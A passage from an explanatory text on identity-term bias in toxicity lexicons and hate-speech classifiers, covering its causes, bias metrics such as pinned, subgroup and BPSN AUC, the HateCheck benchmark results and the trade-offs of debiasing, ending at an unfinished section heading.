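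A comparison of two Twitter datasets listed the words in each with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse. Founta et al. started one dataset from a random sample and then added some tweets likely to be abusive. Its top ten words were nearly all swear words and insults. Waseem and Hovy built the other by searching for 17 terms, and it contains many sexist remarks about sport. Its top ten words included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer" and "driver".

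Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. They also removed 25 harmless topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, then retrained and retested the classifier on the original data. Its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so part of its original score had come from recognising the topic.

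A few prolific writers can have the same effect. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this dataset, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so scores computed from these tweets partly reflect the vocabularies of three people.

Searching for a word to collect data can also lower its score. The mistaken entries in Hatebase, such as "charlie", brought mostly harmless tweets into the 2017 dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a logistic regression on this data and found negative weights for "charlie", "bird" and "yankees".

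But a neutral word can score high even without biased searching. "Gay" scores 0.93 in the Wikipedia comments, which nobody chose by topic.

### Ordinary uses are scarce

A word's score depends on its harmless uses as much as its abusive ones. According to Zhang and colleagues' counts, about 498 of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic and 370 are not. With the same number of toxic comments, the word would score 0.5 if the collection had about 4,690 harmless comments containing it.

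Neutral uses of "gay" are scarce because editors use Wikipedia's discussion pages to discuss articles, and an editor's sexuality rarely has anything to do with an article's wording. Vandals, however, can use the word as an insult on any page. The word would probably score much lower on a site where people talk about their families and weekends.

The problem is worse for rare terms. "Transgender" appears in about 26 of the training comments, and about five of those (19%) are toxic. The 95% interval for that share is 9% to 38%, so the word may be no more common in toxic comments than in others. Adding ten friendly comments that contain the word would lower its score from 0.69 to about 0.60.

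Comment length also matters. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be shorter, and Borkan and colleagues reported that the imbalance for identity terms was greatest among short comments. A lexicon doesn't account for length, but a neural network can learn that a short comment containing "gay" is usually an insult, which makes "I am a gay man" especially hard for it to classify correctly.

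### Labels depend on who gives them

The causes so far would operate even if everyone agreed on which comments were toxic. Sap and colleagues studied another cause, labellers misreading a dialect. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

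The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset wrongly flagged as offensive 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar gap with logistic regressions whose only inputs are words and short phrases, which makes them similar to a lexicon. The one trained on the 2017 dataset labelled as offensive 17% of tweets by users of black-aligned language and 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned language.

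These gaps don't prove that the labellers were wrong, since casual swearing could be more common in one set of tweets. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which they asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

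The instructions for the second and third groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may simply have followed this hint. The experiment is still good evidence that labellers can label the same tweet differently depending on what they know about its author, and most labellers know nothing about the author.

Labellers' own identities seem to matter less, at least on average. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had 25,500 news comments rated by three pools of Americans: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. The LGBTQ pool was very slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, and the African American pool didn't differ significantly from the control pool.

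The averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All the LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. With only five raters per pool, some gaps this large would probably appear even between two groups of similar people.

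Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those where the pools' averages matched exactly. But Goyal and colleagues had chosen two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than expected by chance.

They also trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. The classifier trained on the control pool's ratings had trouble with harmless sentences containing "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Training on the LGBTQ pool's ratings helped with all four, though only slightly with "gay". Training on the African American pool's ratings helped with "muslim" but worsened results for "gay" and "queer", so raters from one minority can't substitute for raters from another.

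Experience of abuse also affects ratings. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters who had experienced toxic content themselves had 25% higher odds of flagging a comment as an insult and 16% higher odds of flagging it as an identity attack. Those who had only witnessed it had slightly lower odds of doing either.

### Words with several senses

A lexicon gives each spelling one score, which averages over all the spelling's meanings. This raises some identity terms' scores and lowers others. "Gay" scores higher because people also use it as a general insult, and "black" scores lower because it is also a colour.

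Suppose half of the 1,123 Wikipedia comments with "black" use it as a colour, and 9.6% of those are toxic, the same as for comments in general. Since 13.1% of all the comments with "black" are toxic, the share in the other half must be 16.6%. The score would then be 0.65 for the racial sense, compared with 0.59 for the word as a whole. Other senses probably lower the scores of "white", "blind" and "straight" in the same way, so the scores understate how often comments are toxic when they use these words about people.

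### Disability terms

Several of these causes apply to disability terms at once. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected 56 phrases for people with disabilities and used published guidelines to separate recommended phrases, such as "a blind person", from others, such as "a sight-deficient person". They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and measured how much Perspective's toxicity score changed.

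The score rose by an average of 0.057 for the phrases that the guidelines advise against and by 0.007 for the recommended ones. An increase of 0.007 is tiny, but short sentences gave a much worse impression:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

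The two results are compatible because a Reddit sentence contains other words that affect its score, while "I am a deaf person" contains hardly any. The average also combines types of disability, and some types had larger effects than others even with recommended phrases.

Hutchinson and colleagues then looked for a cause in the CivilComments data. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, which corresponds to a score of 0.75. To see what else these comments discussed, they compared them with comments that didn't mention mental illness, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from each group and the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words*. Words more common in the comments that mentioned mental illness included "treatment", with a z-score of 9.6, but also "homeless" (12.2), "guns" (8.4) and "drugs" (6.2). Because the samples were balanced for toxicity,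 these associations can't merely reflect the higher toxicity of comments about mental illness.

Hutchinson and colleagues repeated toxic comments to balance the groups, and the copies add no new evidence, so the z-scores are too high. "Homeless" would probably still pass any reasonable cutoff. They suggest that such associations contribute to bias in classifiers, but they didn't test this by training a classifier without them.

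The wording also affects the score. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) replaced "disability" or "disabled" with other terms in social media posts about disability. They scored the results with two versions of Toxic-BERT, a public classifier, one trained on Wikipedia comments and the other on data meant to reduce bias.

| Terms inserted | Trained on Wikipedia | "Unbiased" version |
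|---|---|---|
| Everyday terms, such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic" | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "visual impairment" | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Terms for people without disabilities | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The everyday group had only five terms, and one of them was "mentally handicapped", which many people now consider insulting. That term may account for much of the group's average. Still, one would expect this pattern if abusive writers prefer everyday words. Few people use "visual impairment" as an insult, for example. This may also be why "disabilities", a rather formal word, scored only 0.45 in the lexicon by Alavi and colleagues.

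### Religious terms

Scores for religious terms vary between datasets. On Wikipedia, "muslim" scores 0.69, "islam" 0.56 and "atheist" 0.47. Wiegand and colleagues report that in a small collection by Warner and Hirschberg, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of the posts were abusive. This corresponds to a score of about 0.96. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also among the words most predictive of abuse in that collection, because antisemites claim that Jews control the American media.

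In the Waseem and Hovy data, most of the racist tweets attack Muslims, and nearly all of them come from the single account mentioned above. High scores for words about Islam in that dataset are therefore very weak evidence of how people generally use those words. Names can also score high. In the Facebook data behind TRAC-1, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse. The lexicon by Alavi and colleagues, which draws on TRAC-1, may reflect the same association.

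Classifier bias also varies by religion. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments about Jews and among the weakest for comments about Christians. They note that this pattern matches which groups people often attack online.

### Is a high score a mistake?

One could object that the scores are correct. In the Wikipedia collection, 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a score of 0.5 for the word would misdescribe the collection. A moderator with time to read only a few hundred comments would find more abuse by starting with those containing the word.

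The 0.93 score is calculated correctly, and it is the useful figure for someone studying the dataset. But if someone copies it into a list of offensive words, readers will take it as a fact about the word. Comments about heterosexual people score 0.77 in CivilComments, while the word "heterosexual" scores 0.39 on Wikipedia. Both figures can accurately describe their datasets, but they can't both measure how offensive the word is.

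Acting on the score also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Deleting every Wikipedia comment containing "gay" would remove 498 toxic comments and 370 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones presumably come from gay people, who have more reason than others to use the word about themselves.

Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the dataset itself as a distorted sample. They imagine an ideal world in which a comment's toxicity is independent of which group it mentions, and they assume that prejudice determined which comments from that world ended up in the data. This is doubtful as a description of real comment sections, because people attack some groups more than others. It makes more sense as a decision that a classifier should need evidence of abuse beyond a group's name before it labels a comment toxic.

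Whether a biased score does harm also depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues note that if a site reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site automatically deletes high-scoring comments, these comments will never appear.

### Slurs, reclaimed slurs and neutral names

A high score means something different for a slur, a reclaimed slur and a neutral name, but readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of word it is. On Wikipedia, "gay", an ordinary name for a group, scores higher (0.93) than "queer" (0.90), which has a long history as a slur.

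A slur's high score is mostly justified, because people use the word mainly to insult a group. The main exceptions are quotations and discussions of the word.

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets now use among themselves, often in a friendly way, though it can still offend when an outsider uses it. Its score averages over both kinds of speaker. Davidson and colleagues found one form of the n-word in about 2.25% of tweets by users of black-aligned language and 0.15% of tweets by users of white-aligned language. In the Founta data, this word and its plural were the two strongest signs of the label "hateful". When Sap and colleagues excluded tweets containing either form, the correlation between African American English and that label fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Most of the apparent link between the dialect and hate therefore came from a word that its speakers often use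 as a greeting. Perspective gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7% and an equivalent greeting with the reclaimed word 90%.

A neutral name, such as "muslim", "deaf" or "gay", isn't offensive, whether an insider or an outsider uses it, unless something else in the sentence makes it so. Its high score comes entirely from how and where people used it in the corpus. Someone who builds a lexicon has to separate slurs, reclaimed slurs and neutral names by hand, because a slur should keep its high score, judging a reclaimed slur requires information about the speaker, and a neutral name doesn't belong on a list of offensive words.

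## Testing a lexicon or classifier for identity-term bias

A lexicon gives each word one score, so its scores can be tested directly. Testing a classifier requires whole sentences, because it may handle "gay" well in one sentence and badly in another.

### Checking a lexicon

The tester starts with a list of identity terms, such as the 51 that Dixon and colleagues drew up, and checks where each term's score ranks among those of perhaps a hundred neutral words that occur about as often. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should choose the neutral words, since picking low-scoring ones would make every identity term's score look high.

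The words need similar frequencies because rare words' scores vary more by chance. Without smoothing, a neutral word that occurs 110 times in the toy corpus will nearly always score between 0.25 and 0.67. "Muslim" also occurs 110 times, so its score of 0.80 stands out. But a neutral word that occurs only 11 times has an 11% chance of scoring 0.80 or more, so the same score would be weak evidence about a rare identity term.

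This comparison covers only the terms someone thought to list. Human ratings of the highest-scoring words can reveal others. Hede and colleagues had two people classify 2,671 words as offensive or not, without reference to any scores. After discussing their disagreements, the two classified 65 words as offensive.

A tester can also use the naive Bayes scores alone to calculate the effect of replacing one word with another. With the scores from the Wikipedia comments, replacing "heterosexual" with "gay" multiplies the estimated odds of toxicity by about 20, whatever else the comment contains.

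### Screening a whole vocabulary

Hede and colleagues wanted to know which words led Perspective to overrate the incivility of American news. They put each of their 2,671 words into five sentences, including "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?". These sentences only mention the word, so even a swear word shouldn't make them uncivil.

The average score was 0.48 for the 65 offensive words and 0.11 for the other 2,606, so Perspective gave offensive words much higher scores even when nobody was using them against anyone. Of the offensive words, 54% reached 0.5 in at least one sentence, as did 50 words that the two judges considered harmless. Seventeen of those 50 words related to identity, including "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", and 23 related to sex or violence, such as "killed". Perspective's developers had already tried to remove the bias against words like "gay" and had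 checked their work with sentences such as "I am gay", but the bias remained in sentences of a different kind.

Hede and colleagues also looked for smaller effects. They used 742 common words as a reference group, with an average score of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Another 325 harmless words scored more than two standard deviations above that average, including "Black", "Catholic" and "she", but also "toddler", "oxygen" and "sleet".

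The cutoff for this second list was only 0.11, which is probably too low, because the reference words all came from passages that Perspective had scored below 0.15. Their scores are therefore likely to be lower and more uniform than those of harmless words in general. An increase of 0.02 will rarely change the decision about a single comment, but it matters more to someone who averages scores over a whole programme, because common words can shift the average.

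### Template tests and equality differences

Dixon and colleagues used templates that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever identity term fills the blank. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the templates with 50 terms gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so a classifier without identity-term bias should make the same mistakes for all of them.

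The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic sentences that it misses. Dixon and colleagues summarise how much these rates vary between terms with two sums:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|

FPR_t and FNR_t are the false positive and false negative rates for sentences containing term t, and FPR and FNR are the rates for all sentences. Suppose a classifier flags 50% of the harmless sentences with "gay" but only 5% of those with "deaf" and 5% of those with "Canadian", and each term appears in the same number of harmless sentences. The overall rate is 20%, so the false positive equality difference, which adds up each term's distance from the overall rate, is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.60.

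The sums grow with the number of terms, so a tester who wants to compare results from different lists should divide each sum by the length of its list. The sums also don't show which terms the classifier handles badly. And a classifier that flags every sentence gets 0, the best possible score, on both sums, so the tester also needs to check the error rates themselves.

Dixon and colleagues report a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their original model, but the maximum for 50 terms is 50, because each term adds at most 1. They trained the model ten times and probably added up the results from all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

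Both sums also depend on the threshold for flagging a sentence. Dixon and colleagues chose the one at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments. A site with a stricter or looser threshold could get quite different results from the same classifier.

### Measures that need no threshold

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the usual way to evaluate a classifier without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A classifier that always scores toxic comments higher has an AUC of 1, and one that scores comments at random has 0.5.

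Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight comments:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.85 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one, so both rows have an AUC of 1. But the classifier is clearly biased, because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.60 also flags both harmless comments with "gay". Computing the AUC separately for each group hides this bias.

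#### Pinned AUC

To bring such a bias to light, Dixon and colleagues mixed comments containing the term with an equally large sample of comments in general:

pinned AUC of t = AUC( s(D_t) + s(D) ), where |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|

Here D is the set of all comments, D_t is the subset of comments that contain term t, and s takes a sample. The eight comments are already such a mix. They form 16 pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, and 14 of these are in the right order. The other two pair the toxic comment at 0.60 with the two harmless comments that scored higher. The pinned AUC for "gay" is therefore 14/16, or 0.875.

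*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a serious weakness in the metric. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights depend on how many toxic and non-toxic comments each group has. Deleting the harmless comment at 0.75 and resampling to keep the two halves equal raises the pinned AUC to 0.91, although the classifier hasn't changed. Similarly, for the first version of Perspective, removing half of the harmless test sentences with "gay" raised the pinned AUC for the word from 0.87 to 0.91.

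Harmless comments containing "gay" are scarce in real data, so pinned AUC tends to understate bias for the words where bias is most likely.

#### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Borkan and colleagues keep the comparisons separate in their paper on measuring bias with real data. They call comments that mention a group the "subgroup" and all other comments the "background". "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

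subgroup AUC = AUC( D_g⁻ + D_g⁺ )

BPSN AUC = AUC( D⁺ + D_g⁻ )

BNSP AUC = AUC( D⁻ + D_g⁺ )

D_g is the subgroup, D is now only the background, and the plus and minus signs mark toxic and non-toxic comments. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for the reverse. The eight comments give these results:

| Measure | What it compares | Pairs in the right order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
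| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments with "gay" | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | Toxic other comments and harmless comments with "gay" | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic comments with "gay" and harmless other comments | 4 of 4 | 1 |

A low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC shows that an identity term is acting as a signal of toxicity. The term raises the score of every comment that contains it. Harmless comments with the term then score in the same range as toxic comments without it, while toxic comments with the term become even easier to tell from harmless background comments. Deleting the comment at 0.75 changes none of the three values.

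The reverse pattern, a high BPSN AUC with a low BNSP AUC, means the classifier underrates abuse of the group. A low subgroup AUC means it poorly separates hostile comments about the group from friendly ones.

The first version of Perspective showed this pattern on the template sentences for "homosexual", with a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.43 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00. Because the BPSN AUC was below 0.5, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not.

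Results on real comments are messier. Surana trained a small BERT variant on CivilComments and got an overall AUC of 0.940. The table gives results for some of the groups, before any attempt to reduce the bias. A dash means there were too few toxic comments to calculate a value.

| Group mentioned | Test comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | – |
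| White people | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | – |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | – |
| Christians | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

Comments about white people have a low BPSN AUC and a high BNSP AUC, but their subgroup AUC is just as low as their BPSN AUC. The classifier scores harmless comments about white people as too toxic and is also bad at telling them from hostile comments about the same group. BNSP values are missing for the other groups with low BPSN values, so the pattern can't be confirmed for them, even with a test set of 20,000 comments.

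All three AUCs can also miss a bias too weak to put comments in the wrong order. To detect smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues use the average equality gap, the probability that a harmless sentence with the term outscores another harmless sentence, minus ½. A gap of 0 means no shift. In the first version of Perspective, "bisexual" had a BPSN AUC of 0.97 but a gap of 0.35. Such a shift matters less to a site with a well-chosen threshold than to a researcher who compares average scores.

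### Swapping one identity term for another

A tester can also take a comment, replace its identity term with another, and see whether the score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They measure the effect for a comment x as

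gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the classifier's score and x′ stands for each version of the comment with a different identity term. Averaging over many comments gives the counterfactual token fairness gap.

A comment's score shouldn't always stay the same when one identity term is swapped for another. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" isn't, and a stereotype about one group may make no sense for another. Garg and colleagues therefore focus on non-toxic comments, which usually stay non-toxic after a swap. Some swaps also produce odd sentences, such as "Jews go to church".

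A small gap doesn't mean the classifier is accurate, because it could give every version of a comment the same wrong score. A classifier could also have equal error rates for two groups on real comments but give different scores when one group's term is swapped for the other's, if people discuss the two groups in different contexts.

Any change of wording may move a score slightly, so it helps to include a swap that shouldn't matter. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) swaps terms for Muslims and LGBTQ people with terms for Christians and straight people, and includes a change from "Christian" to "Protestant" as a placebo.

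The method also works for names. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019, *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*) replaced a "he" or "she" in 1,000 comments from each of four online sources with the names of controversial public figures. No name raised or lowered the average toxicity score on Reddit comments by much more than 0.03. But the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names for the same comment averaged more than 0.10, and depending on the threshold, a swap changed roughly 10% to 40% of the set of comments labelled toxic. The effect was larger in comments with low original scores, probably because they contained little else that suggested toxicity.

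### HateCheck

Templates can test more than plain statements about a group. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 tests with 3,728 short texts, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats and slurs. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Many texts come from templates that cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five people checked every text, and Röttger and colleagues removed texts with unclear labels.

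They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on the 2017 dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and one on the Founta dataset, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classified correctly around the end of 2020.

| Kind of text | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "I live with two ___" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
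| Positive, such as "I love ___" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Negated hate, such as "No ___ deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja's perfect results on neutral and positive statements mean little, because it missed 91% of the hate. Perspective caught most of the hate but flagged nearly half of the positive statements.

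Perspective was also about equally accurate for each of the seven groups, classifying about 80% of the template texts correctly. But comparing these groups with each other can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. To find that, a tester also needs sentences about people in general, or about groups that rarely attract abuse.

The first BERT classifier was right on only 35% of the texts about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The people who labelled its training data tended to treat sexist words as merely offensive, which may explain much of the difference.

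*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten more languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

### Current language models

Recent language models do much better on HateCheck, and most of their remaining bias is of another kind. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95.

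To compare groups fairly, Wang and Song used only the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. They calculated each group's excess error as

Δ_g = average over templates of ( e_tg − average of e_th over the other six groups h )

where e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. A template that a model gets wrong only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. One that it gets wrong for every group adds nothing.

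Most of the gaps in false positives between groups disappeared when the texts had identical wording. On the full set of texts, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. With identical wording, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, or three or four templates. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so a small bias may remain.

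The gaps in missed hate persisted. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM and close to zero for MiniMax.

The models also generated reasons for their decisions. Hy4's reasons described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. They followed this pattern in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

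Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and adding it raised Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

These results may not hold for other models, since Chinese companies developed all four. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so its texts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the overall accuracy.

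### What templates cannot show

HateCheck's texts average about nine words and have clear labels, so a high score on them may be a poor guide to performance on harder material. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports much weaker results for eight language models on other texts, with an average AUC of 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ people and 0.57, only slightly better than guessing, for hate against women. The models also differed, so the texts may not explain the whole gap.

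Real comments can also reveal more bias than templates. Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and larger differences between groups on CivilComments than on template sentences, although mostly the same groups had the worst results. The CivilComments test also covered phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a list of identity terms would miss.

Templates also can't show how many real comments a bias affects, because the sentences a classifier fails on might be ones that nobody writes. Estimating how many harmless comments a site would delete requires labeling a sample of that site's comments.

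The cause of a gap between groups is harder to find when the wording also differs between them, as it does in real comments. A test in *PersonaHate* (2026) has the same problem, though its texts were written by language models. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gets an F1 of 92.8 on the texts about Christians and 63.5 on those about straight people, but the second set may be harder to classify. Templates rule out that explanation, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

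Passing both kinds of test doesn't prove that a classifier is unbiased. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a public classifier whose developers had trained it to do well on AUC measures of identity bias. They took the classifier's internal representations of 1,000 random tweets, moved each slightly towards the representation of sentences such as "Black people are wonderful", and counted how often the toxicity score rose.

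Positive descriptions of gay people, Black people and Muslims often raised the score, while positive descriptions of unspecified people ("They are wonderful") didn't. However, even very negative descriptions of disabled people had no consistent effect on the score.

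## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

A lexicon's owner can change a word's score by editing the list. Changing how a trained classifier handles the same word is harder, because the classifier doesn't store the word's score as a single number. In both cases, the main drawback to check for is abuse that the system used to catch and now misses.

### Taking group names off the list

The quickest fix is to delete neutral group names from the lexicon. Naive Bayes then ignores them, which has the same effect as scoring each one 0.5. Capping scores at 0.5 instead would lower the high ones but leave the low ones unchanged. In the Wikipedia comments, a cap would bring "gay" down from 0.93 but leave "bisexual" at 0.24, so "bisexual" would still count as evidence that a comment is non-toxic, even in a comment attacking bisexual people. Deletion is safer because that 0.24 is based on about one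 toxic comment.

Both repairs cover only the words that someone thought to list. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) reused the 25 identity words picked by Kennedy and colleagues, and found at least one of them in only 4% to 21% of the comments in each of four datasets. The list included "africans" but not "african", and the paper's classifier flagged a harmless comment about African poachers.

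Deleting group names may also let hateful posts through. A post that demands the deportation of all Muslims may contain no insults, so "muslim" could be the only word with a high score. Kennedy and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on single words, which works much like a lexicon. They removed the 25 words from the Gab posts in both their training and test data. They also ran the classifier on 12,500 New York Times texts that contained the words, assuming that none was hateful. The table converts their percentages into counts.

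| | Words kept | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Gab posts caught, out of 372 | 211 | 194 |
| Harmless Gab posts flagged, out of 1,214 | 125 | 161 |
| New York Times texts flagged, out of 12,500 | about 3,050 | about 1,285 |

The objection is right, but the loss was fairly small. The classifier caught 17 fewer hateful posts and flagged about 1,760 fewer newspaper texts. On Gab, however, removing the words made the classifier miss more hateful posts and wrongly flag more harmless ones, probably because it had to rely more on words that also appear in harmless posts. Deletion looks worthwhile on a site where most mentions of a group resemble those in a newspaper, but not on a forum full of hateful rhetoric.

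One reply to the objection is that group names are weak evidence, since 42% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are harmless. A moderator can also keep the names on a second list that sends comments to a person instead of deleting them. And a classifier that takes context into account may catch the deportation post without flagging every mention of Muslims, though how well that works depends on the training method, as the experiments below show.

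### Keeping different kinds of words apart

Deleting identity terms is safe only if slurs stay on the list, so the builder has to sort the words first. Zhou, Sap and colleagues sorted words into three categories in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) and measured how each category related to the toxicity labels in the Founta dataset. They also trained the neural model RoBERTa on this data and counted how often it flagged harmless tweets containing words from each category.

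| Category | Examples | Correlation with the toxic label | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of minority groups | "gay", "female", "Muslim" | 0.04 | 10% |
| Slurs, outdated terms and reclaimed slurs | "queer" | 0.26 | 86% |
| Swear words that don't refer to a group | | 0.67 | 65% |

The 86% is less alarming than it looks because the study's percentages are consistent with a test set that had only 14 harmless tweets in that category, 12 of which the model flagged.

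Neutral names have a low correlation partly because only about 4% of the tweets contain one. But slurs are just as rare, and their correlation is six times as high. A single list of "bad words" mixes these categories, but a builder who adds a category column can give each its own rule. A game for children might block swear words and slurs, while a forum for adults might block only slurs. Zhou and colleagues put reclaimed slurs with the other slurs, so a site that wants to treat them differently needs a fourth category.

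### Adding ordinary comments

"Gay" scores 0.93 partly because Wikipedia's editors rarely use the word in ordinary conversation. One can calculate how many harmless comments would have to be added to the 127,820 that Dixon and colleagues used to correct this.

Their percentages imply that the word appears in 368 toxic comments, or 3% of them, and in 271 of the 115,549 harmless ones. To score 0.5, it has to be as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones. If n is the number of added comments, then

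(271 + n) / (115,549 + n) = 0.03

which gives an n of about 3,300.

| Harmless comments added | Score for "gay" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 271 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 3,300 | 0.50 |

Doubling the number of harmless comments that contain a word barely changes its score, so adding a few dozen won't correct the score of a common word. A rare word such as "transgender", however, would need only about 26 more harmless comments.

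For a lexicon, however, the builder could simply set a word's score to 0.5 instead of adding text until it reaches 0.5. If the 3,300 additions come from encyclopedia articles, they will also lower the scores of other words common in those articles, such as "film" or "born". It makes more sense to collect comments from the site where the lexicon will be used and see what score results, without aiming for a particular one. If "gay" still scores 0.8 there, then people on that site do use it much more in toxic comments, and the builder still has to decide whether the word belongs on the list.

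### Scoring phrases

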